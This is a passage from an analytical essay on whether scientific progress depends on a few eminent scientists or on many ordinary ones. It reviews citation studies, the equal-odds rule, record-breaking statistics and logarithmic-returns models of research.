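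They also found a possible reason for the pattern. They divided the authors in the philosophy journal into six groups by number of publications and counted how many papers each group had written on each of 29 topics. Neighbouring groups had similar interests, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation between the most and least prolific groups was only 0.5. In bacteriology, the corresponding correlations were 0.59 and 0.28. Scientists mostly cite work on their own subject, so if prolific authors gather around certain problems, they will cite one another more often, even without any special regard for one another's work.

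Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, made the comparison that Oromaner had called for, on a much larger scale. They took all of the roughly 870,000 articles and proceedings papers from 2003 in 6,578 journals and traced nearly ten million references to papers published since 1996. They counted each paper's citations in the five years after publication and sorted both the citing and the cited papers into six classes, from the top 1 per cent of a field down to the less cited half.

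Bornmann and colleagues reasoned that if the Ortega hypothesis is right, papers at every level of impact should cite medium-impact work equally often. If the Newton hypothesis is right, top papers should cite earlier top papers more often than medium-impact papers do. They found the second pattern in the life, health, physical and social sciences, the four fields they studied.

The size of the effect varied by field. In the life and health sciences, more than 20 per cent of all references went to papers in the top 1 per cent. Among references from the top papers themselves, the figure was over 50 per cent, according to Nintil's reading of the life sciences chart. So the best papers cited the top 1 per cent perhaps two and a half times as often as papers in general did. The differences were much smaller in the physical sciences, which include the Coles' own field, and smaller still in the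 social sciences. The social science result is also the least reliable, because only 3 per cent of the references there led to journals in the database, compared with 43 per cent in the life sciences.

Lazy citing could have produced the same pattern, since authors might cite a famous paper because everyone else does. Bornmann and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis using only the references in 2003 papers to papers from 2002. The results barely changed, even though citing authors could hardly have known which of these recent papers would become famous. This check is the best feature of the study, but authors could still see that a new paper came from a well-known laboratory. Topic could also matter. Papers in a fast-moving speciality cite the latest work on the same problem and then collect many citations themselves, which would also lead top papers to cite other top papers.

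The test also rejects the Ortega hypothesis very easily. Suppose 20 of a top paper's 40 references are to other top papers, compared with eight of 40 for an average paper. These proportions are close to those in the life sciences. The hypothesis fails because the shares are unequal, yet half of the top paper's references are to work outside the top 1 per cent, and the paper may well have depended on some of it. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether scientists could have made the important advances with only top-level work to refer to. They nevertheless suggest that it would be sensible to concentrate money on scientists with a record of high-impact papers, especially in the life and health sciences.

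### What reference lists leave out

All these studies assume that a list of references is a fair record of what a scientist used. In *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), Michael and Barbara MacRoberts compared papers with their bibliographies and found that the bibliographies showed very little of the influence on the papers. Kretschmer and Müller give the MacRobertses' estimate as about 15 per cent. In *Testing the Ortega hypothesis: Facts and artifacts* (1987), the MacRobertses called the findings of the Coles and their successors artefacts and urged that any policy based on them be suspended.

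Influences can go uncited for ordinary reasons. A paper may build on ten earlier ones, and the next author may cite only that paper. Nintil mentions the young Einstein, who was famous for not citing anyone, although historians know he drew on Ernst Mach and Max Planck.

Nobody knows whether the 85 per cent of influences that go uncited come from the same sort of people as the 15 per cent that are cited. If they do, the missing influences matter little. But suppose award winners account for 70 per cent of cited influences, as in the Coles' table, and only 26 per cent of uncited ones, which is their share of the profession. They would then account for about 33 per cent of all influences, not far above that share. If they account for 80 per cent of uncited influences, the overall figure is 78.5 per cent, and the Coles' figure understates their influence.

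Nintil favours the second possibility. Biologists often mention the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, without citing the people who developed it. If they always did, the heavily cited early paper by Kary Mullis and colleagues would have many more citations. This argument works for famous methods, but may not work for the many small improvements to equipment that no famous paper describes. Nederhof and van Raan, who generally defended citation counts, wrote in 1987 that many "mediocre" scientists work on instruments and in applied fields, where few people cite them although science could not do without them. Counting the missing citations to famous methods would weaken the Ortega hypothesis, while counting those to lesser-known work would strengthen it, but the size of neither effect is known.

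Some references don't record any influence. Kretschmer and Müller quote a finding by Moravcsik and Murugesan (1975) that a large fraction of references are perfunctory. Authors may also copy references from other papers without reading the works they cite, and Hoerman and Nowicke found signs of this in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis itself. They gathered more than thirty articles that test or discuss the hypothesis. Seven repeat the Coles' version of the Ortega quotation, and six of these contain the same three small mistakes that Jonathan Cole made in his dissertation. The 1972 article also gave the wrong page numbers, and five others gave the same wrong numbers.

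Snizek miscited the book as *The Revolution of the Masses*, and Nederhof and van Raan repeated the error in two papers. In 1987 Snizek defended citation analysis against the MacRobertses and wrote of the "extreme care" that he and others took with it.

A shared mistake doesn't prove copying. Hoerman and Nowicke think that Eugene Garfield, who founded the *Science Citation Index*, had read Ortega, although one of his articles has the Coles' wrong page numbers. Still, three identical mistakes in six articles are hard to explain without copying. Copying probably makes citations more concentrated than influence is, because an author who copies from other people's reference lists is most likely to find works that already appear on many of them.

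The same articles also contain an example of influence that went uncited. Twenty-six of them use the phrase "Ortega hypothesis", which comes from Jonathan Cole, but only 14 cite him or his brother. Several cite Ortega instead, for an idea he probably didn't hold. A sociologist reconstructing this debate from its references would give too much credit to Ortega, a famous philosopher, and too little to Cole, whom people had actually read. This is one small literature, though, so it is weak evidence about how physicists cite experiments.

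The Coles had already considered critical citations in a 1971 article, where they argued that a mistake important enough to attract frequent criticism is probably a significant contribution anyway. In a 1974 letter, they sorted their critics into those who thought citations a poor measure of quality and those who thought their conclusion about the number of scientists did not follow from the data. Their Nobel figures are a fair answer to the first group, at least for physics, but not to the second. They returned to the dispute in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis: Milestone or millstone?* (Cole and Cole, 1987), which appeared in the same issue as the MacRobertses' attack.

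### How much could be luck

Turner and Chubin (1976), in *Another Appraisal of Ortega, the Coles, and Science Policy*, proposed a third possibility, the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, named after the book of the Bible in which the race is not to the swift. On this view, scientists differ only slightly in talent, and chance plays a large part in who becomes eminent.

Chance alone can produce an elite. If a thousand equally able physicists each had a one-in-ten chance of writing a major paper in any year, about 590 of them would have written none after five years. Roughly 80 would have written two or more, and these 8 per cent would account for about a third of all the major papers. A sociologist who then counted citations would find that everyone else relied on a small group, although its members were no more able than the rest.

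The Coles' citation counts could also support the opposite of their proposal. If science depends on a few exceptional people, it can lose many of the others without much harm. But if eminence is mostly luck, halving the number of physicists also halves the number of major papers, and first-rate findings grow in proportion to the size of science. We cannot tell these cases apart from citation patterns unless we also know whether the same people keep succeeding.

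The 80 lucky physicists in the imaginary field would do no better than anyone else over the next five years, because pure luck does not persist. Real careers are more consistent, which could mean that talent differs. It could also mean that early success brings prestige and money, which bring more success, a process the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect.

Bornmann and colleagues assumed that the Ecclesiastes hypothesis predicts no connection between the impact of a paper and the impact of the work it cites. They found a connection, so they rejected the hypothesis. Nintil points out that this rules out only pure luck, because the connection would also appear if chance decided who becomes prominent and prominent scientists then attracted both attention and citations. Nintil then turns to direct evidence on prestige.

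That evidence suggests that prestige has a fairly small effect on citations. Azoulay and colleagues (2013) studied biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had chosen for generous long-term funding. The honour could not have improved papers they had already published, so any extra citations to those papers must have come from prestige. Papers from the year before the appointment gained about three citations on average, and this advantage shrank to about one within ten years. Papers published two or more years before the appointment gained none. Li and colleagues (2020) found that scientists' citations per paper fell by about 11 per cent after they won a Nobel Prize, but later recovered.

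But these scientists were already well known, so the studies don't show how much a lucky result or a famous supervisor helped them at 25, when it might have mattered most. Bol and colleagues (2018) studied younger scientists in the Netherlands. Winners of an early-career grant later received about three times as much funding as the losers and were twice as likely to become full professors. Close to the cut-off, however, Bol and colleagues found no difference in citations. Early success may therefore increase a scientist's salary and budget more than their citations.

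### Whether science could do with fewer scientists

Even if citations are an accurate record of influence and eminent scientists owe their position to talent, the Coles' conclusion about the size of science doesn't follow from their data.

Their figures cover only direct references. An eminent physicist may cite another eminent physicist who relied on measurements by people nobody remembers. If 70 per cent of references at every step go to award winners, a chain of three references has only about a 34 per cent chance of passing through award winners alone (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so about two thirds of such chains would include at least one physicist without an award. Some of those references will be perfunctory, so this doesn't prove that the elite needed the ordinary work. But even if only a small share of references go to ordinary work, a large share of discoveries can have some ordinary work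 behind them.

Other contributions are never cited. An unpublished failed experiment can save a colleague a year of work, and technicians keep instruments running. Kretschmer and Müller add that when eminent scientists propose new ideas, average scientists do much of the routine work of testing them. They therefore concluded that the Newton and Ortega hypotheses can both be true, since eminent scientists may get most of their ideas from one another but still need other people to test them.

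The Coles answered that ordinary scientists are replaceable. They wrote that it would be hard to replace the work of Murray Gell-Mann, the physicist who proposed quarks, but much easier to replace someone he cited once. They compared less distinguished scientists to laboratory technicians, who do necessary work that many other people could do.

This is a large concession to the Ortega hypothesis. If the tasks are necessary, first-rate work depends on ordinary work, and the only remaining question is how many people it takes. We can't infer that number from each scientist being replaceable. Each of a city's bus drivers is replaceable too, but the city couldn't keep the same timetable if it dismissed most of them.

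Nintil illustrates the Coles' argument with three top researchers who cite 30 papers by 30 of the other 100 scientists. The remaining 70 receive no citations, so science could in theory progress without them. But an administrator cutting their posts would have to know in advance who they were. If 70 of the 100 posts were cut at random, only about nine of the 30 cited scientists would remain. The work of the other 21 would get done only if the remaining scientists had the time and skill to do it.

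Another possible objection is that science needs ordinary scientists to train the next generation. The Coles replied that the elite mostly trains itself, since 80 per cent of American Nobel laureates and 69 per cent of the members of the National Academy of Sciences had taken their doctorates at only nine universities. These figures are a good reason to think doctoral training could continue in fewer places. They are weaker evidence that those universities produced the talent, because the universities could also choose among the best applicants. The figures also leave out the teachers who taught those applicants before they were 22.

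The Coles thought that university departments could recognise in advance which applicants had high potential. In physics, they had in mind something like halving the number of new doctorates. This would not require perfect judgement, because a department that turns away the weaker half of its applicants only needs to rank the next Gell-Mann in the stronger half.

Selection committees have some ability of this kind. Nintil cites a study by Li and Agha of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among applicants with similar backgrounds, a review score one standard deviation worse predicted about 15 per cent fewer citations. This is useful to someone with a limited budget, but the difference is small compared with the gap between an average scientist and a Nobel laureate, which the Coles had put at about ten to one. The applicants Li and Agha studied were also established researchers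 with detailed research plans, while students applying for a doctorate have usually done very little research to judge.

The Coles worried more about students' choices. If science shrank and offered fewer posts, some of the most gifted students might go into other careers before any department could select them. The Coles thought a better balance between new doctorates and available jobs might eventually make science a more attractive career, but they left the question open.

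Stephen Cole later changed his mind about the conclusion. In *Little science, big science revisited*, he and Meyer wrote that their count of new American physicists did not support the 1972 article's assumption that science could shrink without advancing more slowly.

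## Counting good scientists as science grew

Stephen Cole changed his mind because of a count he and Meyer made for *Little science, big science revisited*. They recorded how many new assistant professors American physics departments with doctoral programmes appointed each year from 1963 to 1975. Appointments rose sharply in the early 1960s and then fell sharply. The share of each year's recruits who met their low standard, one citation within three years of appointment, stayed roughly the same whether departments had hired many people or few.

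The slump makes this a better test of the growth claim than a period of steady growth, when almost anything that accumulates will seem to keep pace with science. Suppose 70 per cent of the recruits in an ordinary year earned a citation. Under the square-root law, doubling the number of recruits would multiply the number cited by only 1.4, so the share would drop to about 50 per cent and recover once hiring slowed. Cole and Meyer found no such dip. Their data also leave less doubt about cause and effect, since departments presumably hired more physicists because they had more money and students, not because physics had just produced many great discoveries.

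However, departments choose their assistant professors from a much larger number of new doctorates, so the weaker physicists whom the boom attracted may have gone into industry or taught at colleges without doctoral programmes, where Cole and Meyer's count would have missed them. The share also didn't rise in the slump, which is a little odd, since departments could presumably choose from more candidates for each post. Either the hiring committees could not tell who was better, or one citation was too easy to get for the difference to show.

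According to *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, papers published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2003 averaged 8.8 citations. Nearly 70 per cent had fewer than ten, and 11 had more than 1,000. In Cole and Meyer's count, a physicist who wrote one of those 11 papers would count no more than one with a single citation. Their result therefore addresses only part of the Coles' 1972 proposal. Halving the number of recruits would have roughly halved the number whose work anybody used, but not necessarily the number of major discoveries.

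### Great names of the nineteenth century

Wagner-Döbler set the threshold much higher. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, he compared the number of first-rate contributors to nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the total number of people working in each field. For physics, he drew on the *Catalogue of Scientific Papers*, an index of the century's journal articles. He seems to have identified the first-rate contributors from Gascoigne's *A Historical Catalogue of Scientists and Scientific Books* (1984), so a physicist would have counted as first-rate if historians still thought him worth listing a century later.

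Once the two disciplines had matured, the number of first-rate contributors grew roughly as the logarithm of the total, as Rescher had claimed. In their early phases, the square root of the total fitted better. Wagner-Döbler also confirmed that the higher the class of work, the more slowly it grew.

Mathematics and physics followed similar patterns, which is a problem for one of Rescher's explanations. If returns fall because each generation of instruments costs far more than the last, they should fall faster in physics than in mathematics, where the main expense is people. The nineteenth century is not an ideal period for testing this, because much of its physics needed only modest equipment. But something other than the cost of instruments must have slowed growth in the number of great mathematicians, or at least in the number whom historians remember.

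The logarithm fit the overall trend much better than it fit any particular period. Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors gained from a given percentage increase in manpower fluctuated strongly, which he took as a sign that science advances in cycles. Chance may account for some of the fluctuation. If a field gains nine first-rate contributors in an average decade, random variation alone will often make the number six or twelve. A high threshold for counting contributors as first-rate unavoidably leaves small numbers, which make it hard to distinguish a cycle from chance or a logarithm from some other slowly rising curve.

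One of his notes compares a class of 90 with a total of 2,286 and places it between two of Rescher's quality levels, the square root of the total (48) and its three-quarters power (331). But 90 is also about 27 times the base-10 logarithm of 2,286, and about 4 per cent of 2,286. If we can choose the constant, a single pair of numbers fits all of these laws, so we can only tell them apart by looking at how the numbers change over time.

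Like the textbooks and prizes in Rescher's evidence, the catalogue could have produced the logarithm by itself. If a historian had room for 50 physicists from each decade, the list would grow from 50 names to 100, then 150, then 200. If the number of people who had ever published on physics doubled every decade, the number of names listed would follow the logarithm of that total exactly, whatever the physicists discovered. In the first decades, the historian would have had room for most of the few physicists there were, so the list would have grown faster relative to the total until the space ran out. Wagner-Döbler found the same sequence of faster early growth followed by a logarithm.

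This makes a logarithmic fit to a list of famous people weak evidence for a logarithmic law of discovery, but it does not prove that Gascoigne or his sources worked to a quota, even an unconscious one. A strict quota would have produced a steady number of names per decade. The strong fluctuations may count against a quota, although they could also reflect uneven growth in the number of physicists.

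Wagner-Döbler also looked at what mathematicians had produced and found constant or even increasing returns in new formulas, theorems and axioms. He therefore suggested reading Rescher's principle as one of scientific "mass production". Within this single discipline, results grew at least as fast as the number of people, while the number of great names grew more slowly. Rescher would have expected this, since he never applied the logarithm to ordinary results. A supporter of proportional growth could reply that a fixed share of those theorems may have been first-rate, even if their authors never became famous.

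### Papers that follow a discovery

Economics offers an example of first-rate work increasing output, whereas the counts so far treat output as the cause. Holub, Eberharter and Tappeiner (2001), in *Internationale Verflechtungen und Einflüsse in der Modernen Wachstumstheorie*, collected all 3,122 articles on the theory of economic growth that appeared in 46 journals between 1939 and 1992. They dated the start of the field to a 1939 article by Roy Harrod. Both the yearly number of articles and their share of everything the journals published rose until the mid-1960s and then declined until 1986. That year Paul Romer published an article that founded the "new" growth theory, and the yearly number began to rise again from 1987.

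If an important article prompts several hundred ordinary ones, the totals of both will rise together even though the ordinary ones did not lead to any important ones. Suppose each founding article in a specialty attracts 500 followers. A count across specialties will then show proportional growth, with one first-rate article in every 501, but paying economists to write another 500 would not produce another article as important as Romer's. Cole and Meyer's data on physicists are more informative about cause than most data sets, because a change in hiring came first.

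According to *Persistent Inequality in Publishing in Economics* (2026), the number of economists has risen almost sixfold since 1990, but the newcomers publish in lower-tier journals while established authors dominate the top ones. The top 1 per cent of authors had 38.4 per cent of the publication credit in the five leading journals in 1990 and 78.3 per cent in 2025.

The second comparison exaggerates the change, because 1 per cent of a larger profession is more people. In a profession of 1,000 economists, the top 1 per cent is ten people. If 5,000 newcomers join and never publish in the five leading journals, the top 1 per cent becomes 60 people, as many as the top 6 per cent of the original thousand. Those 60 will have a much larger share of the credit than the original ten did, even if the first thousand go on publishing as before.

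The five journals also have limited room, so their contents cannot show whether economists now do six times as much first-rate work. So far, most of the space has not gone to newcomers. This could be because expansion brought in less talented economists, or because editors with too many submissions fall back on familiar names. Reputation also helps an article once it is in print. *Article Popularity* (1986), which traced nearly 6,000 economics articles from 1974 to 1976, found that the author's reputation strongly predicted citations.

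### More papers from the same scientists

Output can also grow because each scientist writes more. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed the *equal-odds rule*, under which every work a scientist produces has, on average, the same chance of being a hit. A scientist who writes twice as many papers should therefore have about twice as many hits.

Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write the rule as *H* = ρ*T* + *u*. Here *T* is the number of works a scientist produces, *H* is the number of hits, ρ is the average hit rate and *u* is the difference between a scientist's actual hits and ρ*T*. If ρ is 5 per cent, a scientist with 40 papers should have about two hits and one with 80 about four. Some scientists can have much better hit rates than others under this rule, as long as prolific scientists have neither better nor worse rates on average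 than the rest.

Simonton argues in *Scientific Creativity* that highly creative ideas should be rare because an idea's creativity is the product of its scores on three criteria, so a very low score on any one makes its creativity very low. Most ideas therefore have little or no creativity, and a scientist who wants more good ones has to risk proportionately more bad ones.

Forthmann and Dumas tested the rule on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. A line that made success proportional to output predicted the surgeons' records better than a more flexible straight line did. The differences between surgeons also widened as output rose, as the rule implies. Elsberg, among the most prolific of the 50, had one of the lowest hit rates.

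The choice of threshold affected the results here too. Output correlated at 0.86 with the number of papers cited at least once, but at only 0.61 with total citations. When Forthmann and Dumas used total citations, six surgeons stood well apart from the others, but the surgeons were much harder to tell apart by the number of papers cited at least once. Cole and Meyer found that large and small cohorts of physicists looked the same at this threshold.

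The sample contains only eminent surgeons, and people who published little had no chance of getting into it. *And, not or* avoids part of this problem by comparing different years in the careers of individual members of the US National Academy of Sciences. In their more productive years, the members' most cited paper usually had more citations than in less productive years, and their least cited paper had fewer. The average paper was no better or worse. This pattern is expected if a scientist's papers are random draws from the same distribution and productive years simply have more draws.

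Neither test shows what would happen if scientists had to write more. A scientist may publish many papers in a year because her experiments went well, and one under pressure to double her output could split each result into two papers. The rule also may not hold for everyone. *Not Quite Equal Odds* reports that, in tests where people think up as many ideas as they can, the relation between quantity and quality depends on a personality trait called openness to experience.

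A much larger study of physicists supports part of the rule. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) followed 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his first paper, and John Fenn won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work he did after Yale forced him to retire.

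Most physicists publish their best paper in the first 20 years of their careers, and Sinatra and colleagues showed that this is because they publish the most in those years. When they shuffled the citation counts at random among each physicist's papers, the typical age at which physicists published their best paper did not change. So a physicist who writes twice as many papers after fifty as before is twice as likely to write their best one after fifty as before.

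Sinatra and colleagues then tried a model in which every paper by every physicist is a draw from one common distribution, so physicists differ only in how many papers they write. But physicists with one very highly cited paper also tended to have well-cited papers in general, which the model could not reproduce. They therefore gave each physicist a constant *Q* and made a paper's citations equal to *Q* times *p*, where *p* is the luck of the project and has the same distribution for everyone. In their estimates, *p* accounts for about four fifths of the variation in citations between papers, measured on a logarithmic scale, and *Q* for the remaining fifth.

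Whether *Q* persists through a career bears on the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, that eminence is mostly luck, because pure luck would not persist. Sinatra and colleagues estimated *Q* separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists. In 95 per cent of cases the difference was no larger than chance would produce, so the same people do keep succeeding. But *Q* is not necessarily talent, because a good university or a famous name could also raise a physicist's citations for decades, and they acknowledge that they don't know where *Q* comes from.

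They found that the papers a physicist published after their best one had, on average, no more citations than the papers before it. This is weaker evidence against the Matthew effect than it seems, because fame could have raised the citations of both groups. A paper published the year before a great success has a famous author for most of its first ten years.

Sinatra and colleagues concluded that writing more papers does little to raise the citations a physicist with a low *Q* can expect for their best paper. In their model, a physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 must write about 100 papers to expect 30 citations for the best one, and writing another 100 would raise that number by only seven. A physicist with a *Q* of 10 could expect about 250 citations for the best of 100 papers, and another 100 would raise that number by more than 50.

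This is consistent with the equal-odds rule, because it concerns the single best paper and the rule concerns the number of good ones. In the same model, doubling the number of papers doubles the expected number above any fixed threshold, because *p* does not depend on how much someone publishes. Both physicists also improve on their previous best by about a fifth or a quarter. A more serious problem for the rule is that physicists with a high *Q* published somewhat more than others. Sinatra and colleagues estimate a correlation of about 0.34 between the logarithms of *Q* and output, so the prolific physicists had slightly better odds with each paper.

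### One expansion at four thresholds

The model also helps explain why Cole and Meyer found proportional growth and Wagner-Döbler did not. We can use Sinatra and colleagues' estimates to calculate how many of 100,000 papers would reach a given number of citations within ten years. A *Q* of 2.5 is about typical of the physicists in their sample.

| Threshold | Papers by authors with *Q* = 1.2 | *Q* = 2.5 | *Q* = 10 |
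|---|---|---|---|
| 1 citation | 87,000 | 97,000 | almost all |
| 10 citations | 11,000 | 31,000 | 83,000 |
| 100 citations | 14 | 200 | 7,600 |
| 200 citations | fewer than 1 | 17 | 1,600 |

The strongest group's advantage over the weakest grows from slight at one citation to more than 2,000-fold at 200 citations.

Now suppose physicists with a *Q* of 10 publish 10,000 papers a year, and the field expands tenfold by adding 90,000 papers from people with a *Q* of 1.2. The measured growth depends on the citation threshold. The number of papers with at least one citation rises almost ninefold, from about 10,000 to 89,000, nearly in proportion to total output. The number with at least ten roughly doubles, from 8,300 to 17,900, and the number with at least 200 stays at about 157.

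If the newcomers had the same mix of *Q* as the existing physicists, all these numbers would rise tenfold. The threshold therefore affects the curve only if expansion changes that mix. Cole and Meyer's constant share fits either case, since almost any mix of physicists would pass their test. The slow growth in Wagner-Döbler's great names suggests that later recruits were less gifted, but the reason could equally be that historians had limited space for names.

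The example is deliberately extreme, and its figures for the top of the distribution, where few papers fall, depend on the distribution's exact shape. Sinatra and colleagues' sample also leaves out people who quit physics early, probably including many who enter during a hiring boom and are pushed out in a slump. Nobody knows whether *Q* changes as a field grows. A larger field might give each physicist better collaborators and instruments, or it might leave less for each of them to discover.

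To settle the matter, someone would have to repeat Cole and Meyer's count with a threshold as demanding as Wagner-Döbler's, but small numbers would again be a problem. In *Article Popularity*, only 0.3 per cent of the articles had more than 100 citations after six years. That is about 18 articles from three years of publishing, or six a year, which could easily be four or eight by chance. A single discipline would probably need a very large boom, or one lasting several decades, before a doubling in first-rate work could be distinguished from chance variation.

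Physics has had at least one change in growth rate large enough to help test Rescher's law. According to *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, the yearly number of articles in those journals doubled every 5.5 years from 1893 until the Second World War, and about every 15 years after the journals had recovered. If all of physics had grown this way, Rescher's law would predict that first-rate findings came nearly three times as often before the war as after it. Proportional growth predicts the opposite, because physicists were publishing far more papers a year after the war. Data from the *Physical Review* alone are not enough to decide between the two, since many of the great papers of the 1920s appeared in German journals. But the predictions differ so much that a broader count could distinguish them even if people disagreed a good deal about which findings were first-rate.

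## Research as a search: when returns are logarithmic and when they are not

Counts of scientists and citations have not settled which curve first-rate findings follow. Another approach is to start from a simple assumption about how researchers make discoveries and calculate how first-rate findings should grow with total output. Two such models can each produce a straight line, a square root or a logarithm, depending on their assumptions. One treats every project as a random draw. In the other, researchers work through a stock of problems, starting with the easiest.

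### Random draws

Suppose the quality of each project's result is random, with the same odds however many projects scientists have already finished. If a first-rate finding is any result above a fixed bar, the number of first-rate findings grows in proportion to the number of projects, as under Simonton's equal-odds rule.

Now suppose a result is first-rate only if it beats every result before it. The second project has a one-in-two chance of beating the first. The third has a one-in-three chance of being the best so far, because the best of three results is equally likely to have come first, second or third. By the same reasoning, the *n*th project produces a first-rate result with probability 1/*n*, however much the results vary in quality. The expected number of first-rate results is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is very close to ln *n* + 0.58 when *n* is large, where ln is the natural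 logarithm. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, each tenfold increase in projects adds about 2.3 first-rate results.

Statisticians call a result that beats all earlier ones a record. Glick, in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, gives the expected number of records as 7.49 in 1,000 draws and 14.39 in a million, and remarks that even mathematicians guess far too high. He checked the formula against 65 years of Vancouver rainfall, for which it predicts 4.76 records. He counted record highs and lows for each month of the year, reading the figures forwards and backwards, and found an average of 4.77.

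The formula fails for athletics. Glick cites Foster and Stuart, who found that records were broken far more often in British athletics than in annual rainfall at Oxford. Athletes train harder than they used to, so later performances tend to be better. Science may resemble athletics more than rainfall, since scientists inherit better methods and instruments than their predecessors had.

Even where the formula holds, it would be hard to recognise in the history of one field. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, explains that records occur independently of one another. It follows that the count after 1,000 draws has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so either five or ten records would be unremarkable. The next record always has an even chance of arriving before the number of draws has doubled, but the average wait is infinite because a few waits are extremely long. A long period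 without a great discovery is therefore poor evidence that a field has run out of them.

Other definitions of first-rate give other curves. A project has probability 10/*n* of being among the ten best so far, and probability 1/√*n* of being among the √*n* best. Adding up these probabilities gives the following expected numbers:

| Projects | Above a bar that 1% clear | Among the √*n* best so far | Among the ten best so far | Best so far |
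|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | about 60 | 56 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 200 | 79 | 9.8 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | about 630 | 102 | 12.1 |

Every column describes the same projects, and the scientists are equally good throughout. This suggests another explanation for the slow growth in Wagner-Döbler's great names. If historians compare each physicist with all earlier ones and keep only those who rank near the top, the list will grow logarithmically even if later physicists are just as gifted and the historians have unlimited space.

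This definition of first-rate suits some fields better than others. It works for the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, where a result below the existing record matters less. It is a poor fit for biology as a whole, because the structure of DNA did not have to outrank the theory of evolution to be a great discovery.

### Patents as records

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) used the statistics of record-breaking to explain why the number of patents each year had stayed roughly constant in American industry, and productivity had grown no faster, even though research employment had grown sixfold in four decades. In his model, researchers draw ideas for making many different goods, and an idea earns a patent only if it beats the best existing technique for its good. The total number of patents on each good therefore grows as the logarithm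 of the number of ideas.

The number of new patents in a year is then proportional to that year's research divided by all past research. If research grows by the same percentage every year, patents arrive at a constant rate. Rescher thought he saw this pattern in the history of science, but Kortum derived it from assumptions about search, without building the logarithm into a definition of importance.

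Counting records does not measure how much each one improves on the last. In an earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, Kortum (1994) showed that constant patenting produces constant percentage growth in productivity only if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution. In this distribution, an idea that beats the current best has the same chance of being at least twice as good, however good the current best is. Each record therefore improves on the last by the same percentage on average, and the best technique improves as a power of the number of draws. If quality follows an exponential distribution, where very good ideas are much rarer, each record adds the same absolute amount on average, and the best technique improves only as the logarithm of that number.

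So the number of breakthroughs can grow logarithmically while their combined value grows much faster. How much faster depends on the power, which Kortum notes is generally put at 0.1 or less by statistical estimates. Ten times as much accumulated research would then raise productivity by at most about 26 per cent. For simplicity, Kortum kept the distribution fixed, so his model leaves out the possibility that a successful idea creates general knowledge that makes later ideas better.

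In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) questioned whether the flow of new ideas had been constant. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise, so Jones also used Kelly and colleagues' count of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents in their text but are related to later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the century but was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980.

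Between 1950 and 2002, breakthrough patents grew by 3.9 per cent a year, or by 2.0 per cent excluding computers and electronics. Neither rate fits a constant flow of breakthroughs. Kortum reports that the number of industrial scientists and engineers grew by 3.6 per cent a year from 1957 to 1989. Breakthroughs therefore grew roughly as fast as the number of researchers if we include computers and electronics, and a little over half as fast if we exclude them. The second result is close to the square-root law. These comparisons are rough, because the periods differ and the second should also exclude the researchers who worked on computers.

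Jones adds that academic publications have grown by 3.3 to 4.4 per cent a year since 1970, depending on the database. This is weak evidence about first-rate findings, because the dispute is over whether they grow as fast as publications.

### Combining old ideas

In Jones's own model, new ideas are recipes that combine existing ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2 to the power *N* recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and 20 make just over a million. By the formula for records, we expect about 7.5 record-breaking recipes from ten ingredients and 14.4 from 20. The expected number of records grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes but is nearly proportional to the number of ingredients, because the logarithm of 2 to the power *N* is proportional to *N*.

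First-rate findings then grow with the logarithm of the number of papers if each paper tests one recipe, but in proportion to the number of papers if each paper adds an ingredient and somebody tries it in every possible combination. The new records are smaller than in Kortum's model, however, because Jones assumes that excellent recipes are very rare. The percentage improvement shrinks with successive records, so the economy needs more and more records to keep growing at the same rate.

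The twenty-first ingredient adds another million recipes, and nobody can test them all. Jones argues that people can quickly dismiss most bad combinations, such as chicken ice cream (the economist George Akerlof's example), much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. This seems less convincing where testing a combination requires an expensive experiment.

Jones also assumes that each recipe's quality is independent of the others', and leaves the case of related recipes to later work. If adding salt to a million bad recipes produces another million bad recipes, the new ingredient adds far fewer useful draws than it would if the recipes were independent. There is better evidence that inventors combine existing technologies. Jones cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination rose from half in the 1800s to more than three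 quarters in recent decades.

### Cheapest problems first

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, reached Rescher's law differently, starting from a theoretical model and finding Rescher's work only afterwards, when his result gave him better search terms. He models a field as a collection of dissimilar problems whose costs range over several orders of magnitude, and assumes that a problem's cost is only weakly related to its benefit.

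Suppose every tenfold range of costs contains about the same number of problems, and researchers solve the cheapest first. Each tenfold increase in total spending then brings roughly the same benefit, as with Rescher's generations of instruments.

Cotton-Barratt argues this in words, but it is easy to derive a formula. Let *c*₀ be the cost of the cheapest problem, and let there be *k* d*c*/*c* problems with costs between *c* and *c* + d*c*, so that every tenfold range of costs contains the same number, 2.3*k*. By the time researchers have solved every problem up to cost *C*, they have solved *k* ln(*C*/*c*₀) of them. They have spent *c* on each problem of cost *c*, which adds up to *k*(*C* − *c*₀). If this equals their total resources *R*, then *C* = *c*₀ + *R*/*k*, and the number solved is

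*k* ln(1 + *R*/(*k* *c*₀)).

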